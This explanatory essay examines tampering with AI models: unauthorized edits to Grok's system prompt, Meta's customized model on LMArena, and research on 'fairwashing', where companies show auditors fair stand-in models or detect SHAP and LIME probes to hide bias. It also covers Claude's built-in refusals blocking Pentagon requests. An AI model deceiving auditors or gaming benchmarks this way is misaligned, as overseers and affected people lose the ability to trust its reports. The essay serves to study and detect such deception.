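In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice acknowledged that someone had changed its chatbot Grok's instructions without authorization. The February change instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI manager blamed an employee, and the company reversed the change once users noticed, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

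The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how someone had gained such access without anyone noticing at first.

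Nobody offered an expert reason for either change, and a maths or coding test would probably have missed both. The February instruction favored the company's owner, regardless of who wrote it. Publishing the prompts makes another crude instruction easier to spot, but it doesn't reveal changes to the model's weights, and outsiders still need a way to check that the published prompt is the one in use.

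Misleading changes can also raise a score. When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people choose the better of two models' answers. Meta's announcement, reproduced by Willison (2025), attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which this version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, The Decoder (2025) reported. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

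According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement that Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human judges. Meta didn't present the change as an expert correction, so this was not motivated tampering in the strict sense, but it is still a reason not to trust an edit merely because the score went up.

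### How a biased model can pass an inspection

An inspector who can't read a model may ask the company to explain it, which gives the company a chance to mislead. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a company with an opaque, unfair model and an auditor who wants to know how it works. The company searches for a simple model that usually gives the same answers but treats groups more equally, and presents it as the explanation of how the original works.

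Their program, LaundryML, builds stand-ins from short lists of if-then rules. It looks for lists that minimize

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the stand-in and the real model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and λ keeps the list short enough to read.

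The researchers tried this on census records of 32,561 Americans, using a random forest that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people whose results the company had to explain, the forest's rates of favorable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best stand-in agreed with the forest for 90.8% of them but had a gap of 5.8 points. An auditing program ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the stand-in. The method worked less well on criminal records from Florida, where the stand-in cut the racial gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the real model only 74.8% of the time.

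High agreement between a model and its stand-in offers little protection, because changing a few answers can hide a large gap. Suppose a model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A stand-in that approves the same people plus 72 more women has a gap of 5.8 points, and it still agrees with the model for 96.4% of people.

Explaining one decision at a time makes deception even easier. LaundryML searched for a separate explanation for each of 2,634 women in the census data whom the forest had classed as low earners. With β at 0.9, it found a rule list for each woman that gave the same answer as the forest and showed no gender gap among similar people. Each woman could have received a plausible explanation even though the model as a whole favored men.

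Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that a misleading stand-in can also justify decisions about people it was not built to explain, and can work for other opaque models. They propose measuring the risk by finding the range of unfairness among all stand-ins that agree closely with the real model. If that range ran from 2 points to 15, for example, an auditor shown a stand-in with a gap of 5 would learn very little about the real model's fairness.

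Standard explanation tools have a different weakness. SHAP, which the prostate cancer researchers used for their bar charts, and a similar tool called LIME test a model on artificial variations of a real person's data. These variations often look unlike anyone in the dataset, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them and applies a harmless rule to them, but applies a biased rule to real people. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this trick and a simpler one. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a rejected applicant's approval. If several changes would have worked, the company can mention only those that don't involve a sensitive feature such as gender.

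An auditor can sometimes catch a misleading stand-in by checking each group separately. In the invented example, the stand-in agrees with the model for every man but for only 92.8% of women. But according to the cherry-picking paper, an honest stand-in will also fit some groups better than others, and no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

### Checking that the inspected model is the one in use

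An auditor can examine a readable model without a stand-in, but still has to know that the company uses that model. The Justice Department also made an allegation of this kind against Practice Fusion, saying that the company falsely told a certifying body that its software could export patient summaries in a standard form, then disabled the feature after receiving the certificate.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who can only question a model through a channel the company controls cannot detect a careful deception, no matter how many questions the auditor asks. The company can use a fair model to answer the auditor and an unfair one to answer its customers. A later version of the paper cites researchers who found large differences between TikTok's official data channel and its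 public interface during the 2024 European elections.

Their solution is a second source of evidence that the company does not control, such as decisions collected from users. The two sources won't match perfectly even if the company is honest. In their experiment, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names, which worked 94.2% of the time. Among 127 checks, an honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches. If the company had altered a tenth of the answers, the formula in the paper gives

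127 × (0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.058) ≈ 19 mismatches.

The experiment detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 such checks. The auditor must also independently measure how often the name-guessing is wrong. If the company could persuade the auditor that 15% of the guesses were wrong, 19 mismatches would look normal.

For an edited hospital model, the second source could be a sample of predictions that doctors saw at the bedside. The auditor would run the same patients' data through the recorded model and compare the results. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes the general problem as still open and points out that laws and public opinion reward a company for appearing fair whether or not it is.

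### Six tests, and how each can fail

Inspecting a model, however thoroughly, shows only what it does, so an investigator who wants to know why it was edited has to look at how the edit came about. The most obvious question is who gains. A marketing department paid for Practice Fusion's pain alert, and that should have stopped the project immediately. But honest experts have interests too. A US hospital usually earns more by admitting more patients, so the asthma edit would benefit the doctors' employer, although it counts in the doctors' favor that their project aimed to treat more people at home. Tampering also doesn't require a payment. The Moody's committee acted to protect the company's reputation.

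It also helps to know whether the reason came before the result. Moody's explained its 2008 downgrades with events that had happened after it decided not to downgrade. The asthma edit does poorly on this test, because the doctors explained the low death rate only after seeing the rule. A patient tamperer could pass it by preparing an excellent medical reason before changing the model.

A principle applied honestly will sometimes hurt the people who apply it. Correcting for past care leads a hospital to admit more patients with asthma, but the same correction could reduce admissions from a group that poor care has made look sicker than it would with good care. If the hospital makes only the corrections that increase admissions, an investigator should be suspicious.

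Editors' past edits are better evidence of whether they would apply a rule against their own interests than their answers are. Asking them is of little use, because they can just say yes. If an honest editor's changes were equally likely to raise or lower a sponsor's sales, the chance of all 14 of Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts favoring the sponsors would be 1 in 16,384. This is only a rough guide, because 13 of those cases are allegations and honest medical advice can favor one drug many times in a row.

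One test is to give experts with no stake in the edit a written question that doesn't reveal what the editor wants. If most of them independently ask for the same change, a hidden motive is a less likely explanation for the edit. Sponsors can still influence the result by choosing which experts or guidelines to consult, and a whole profession can share a mistake. A sound edit may also fail this test because experts can disagree. The German doctors who reviewed risk curves agreed no more than chance would predict.

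An edit whose effects go well beyond its stated purpose needs another explanation. Users noticed the May change to Grok because it affected answers about unrelated subjects. In an additive model, anyone with both versions can confirm that deleting the asthma term changes predictions only for asthmatics. Comparing an edit's effects with its stated purpose works poorly for language models, because safety training done in good faith can make them refuse harmless requests. It also misses a skilled tamperer who changes only a few valuable cases.

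Finally, an investigator can ask whether the people affected knew about the edit. Investors learned of Moody's coding error only from a newspaper. But secrecy sometimes has a good reason, such as keeping criminals from learning how a chatbot's filter works. Disclosure can also be too vague to help, as with Meta's "Experimental" label. Tamperers may also keep thorough private records. Moody's staff discussed their motives in e-mails, which helped investigators only after they gained access to them.

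Honest editors will fail some of these tests, so one failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are tampering, and a test flags 80% of those but also 20% of the honest ones. It flags 40 tampered edits and 190 honest ones, so a flagged edit has only a 17% chance of being tampering. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags it, the chance rises to 46%. Real tests aren't fully independent, since an editor with something to gain is also more likely to keep quiet, so a second failure usually adds less than this.

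### The "woke AI" order

These tests work best when people agree on what the model should do. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, addresses a case where they disagree. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the disclosure requirement with documents such as the system prompt, and generally need not disclose the model's weights.

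The order's supporters can point to a real failure by Google's Gemini chatbot, which drew racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped it from generating images of people in February 2024, explaining that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where this made no sense. The tuning had a defensible purpose, since image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes from their training data, but it affected far more than the cases that justified it. Supporters also argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for political opinions that a few employees built into a product.

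Critics reply that the government is replacing the company's values with its own. Officials decide what counts as neutral, and the order cites only one political side's ideas as an example of bias. A company that wants federal contracts then has a financial reason to change accurate answers that officials dislike, which would itself be motivated tampering. Opposing sides in the dispute over the kidney equation likewise accused each other of putting politics before science.

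Reversing the politics is a useful check on both arguments. Supporters should ask whether they would accept the same order from a future president who named a conservative idea as the distorting ideology, and critics whether they would object if a company had quietly tuned its model toward conservative answers. The disclosure rule holds up better than the neutrality rule under this check, because people can agree that hidden judgements are a problem without agreeing on which judgements are correct.

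### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department also concerns who may decide what a model won't do. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

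On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld one of them by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law defines the risk as someone's ability to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt or control its use. The majority relied on three facts. First, Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way, which left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

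The government's case rests on reliability and accountability. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) describes its lawyers' argument that hidden guardrails reflecting a company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that one of them also worried that Anthropic would "manipulate the software". The company's good motive would not help a soldier whose system refuses an urgent request. Unlike company executives, elected officials also answer to voters for how the military acts.

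Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that dislikes the product can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a new hearing, argues that the ruling gives the government power over every contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". CCIA, an industry group, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

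The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic on the other designation in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." The appeals court disagreed about the motive for the designation it reviewed, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its political views. The appeals case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

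If courts read the law to cover any supplier who can restrict a product, it will not distinguish safety training from sabotage, because every developer that teaches a model to refuse some requests can restrict its product. The department still has a reasonable complaint about restrictions it can't see. It can reject a contract's ban on autonomous weapons before signing, but it can't predict every refusal that might result from training a model to follow broad principles.

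### The tests applied to three edits

The table applies the six tests to the asthma edit, Practice Fusion's pain alert and Anthropic's restrictions on military use of Claude.

| Test | Asthma edit | Pain alert | Claude's restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Patients, if the doctors are right; hospitals, from extra admissions | The opioid company, through sales; Practice Fusion, through its fee | Anthropic may gain in reputation, but told the court it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
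| Did the reason come first? | Partly: doctors already feared asthma but explained the pattern afterwards | No: both companies wanted more prescriptions from the start | Yes: the contract contained the bans before the department asked to relax them |
| Does the editor apply the rule at a cost? | Yes: the project also gave up its most accurate networks | No sign of it | Yes: Anthropic kept the bans and lost its contracts with the department |
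| Do independent experts agree? | Probably on the danger, but nobody has surveyed them | No, if the charge about CDC guidelines is correct | They disagree |
| Is the effect confined? | Yes, after a check of the two-feature terms | Unknown | Disputed: the bans are narrow, but built-in restrictions also blocked other government requests |
| Did those affected know? | Researchers published the edit | Not before the investigation | The bans were in the contract, but users could not foresee every refusal |

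The pain alert fails most of the tests and passes none. The asthma edit does much better. Its weakest point is that the explanation came after the result, which further evidence about asthmatics could fix.

Anthropic's motives for restricting Claude seem sincere, since a company that only wanted money would probably have accepted the department's terms. But sincerity doesn't settle whether a private company or an elected government should decide how the military uses AI. Even if an investigator proved that everyone at Anthropic acted in good faith, the department could still reasonably want a supplier that refuses less.
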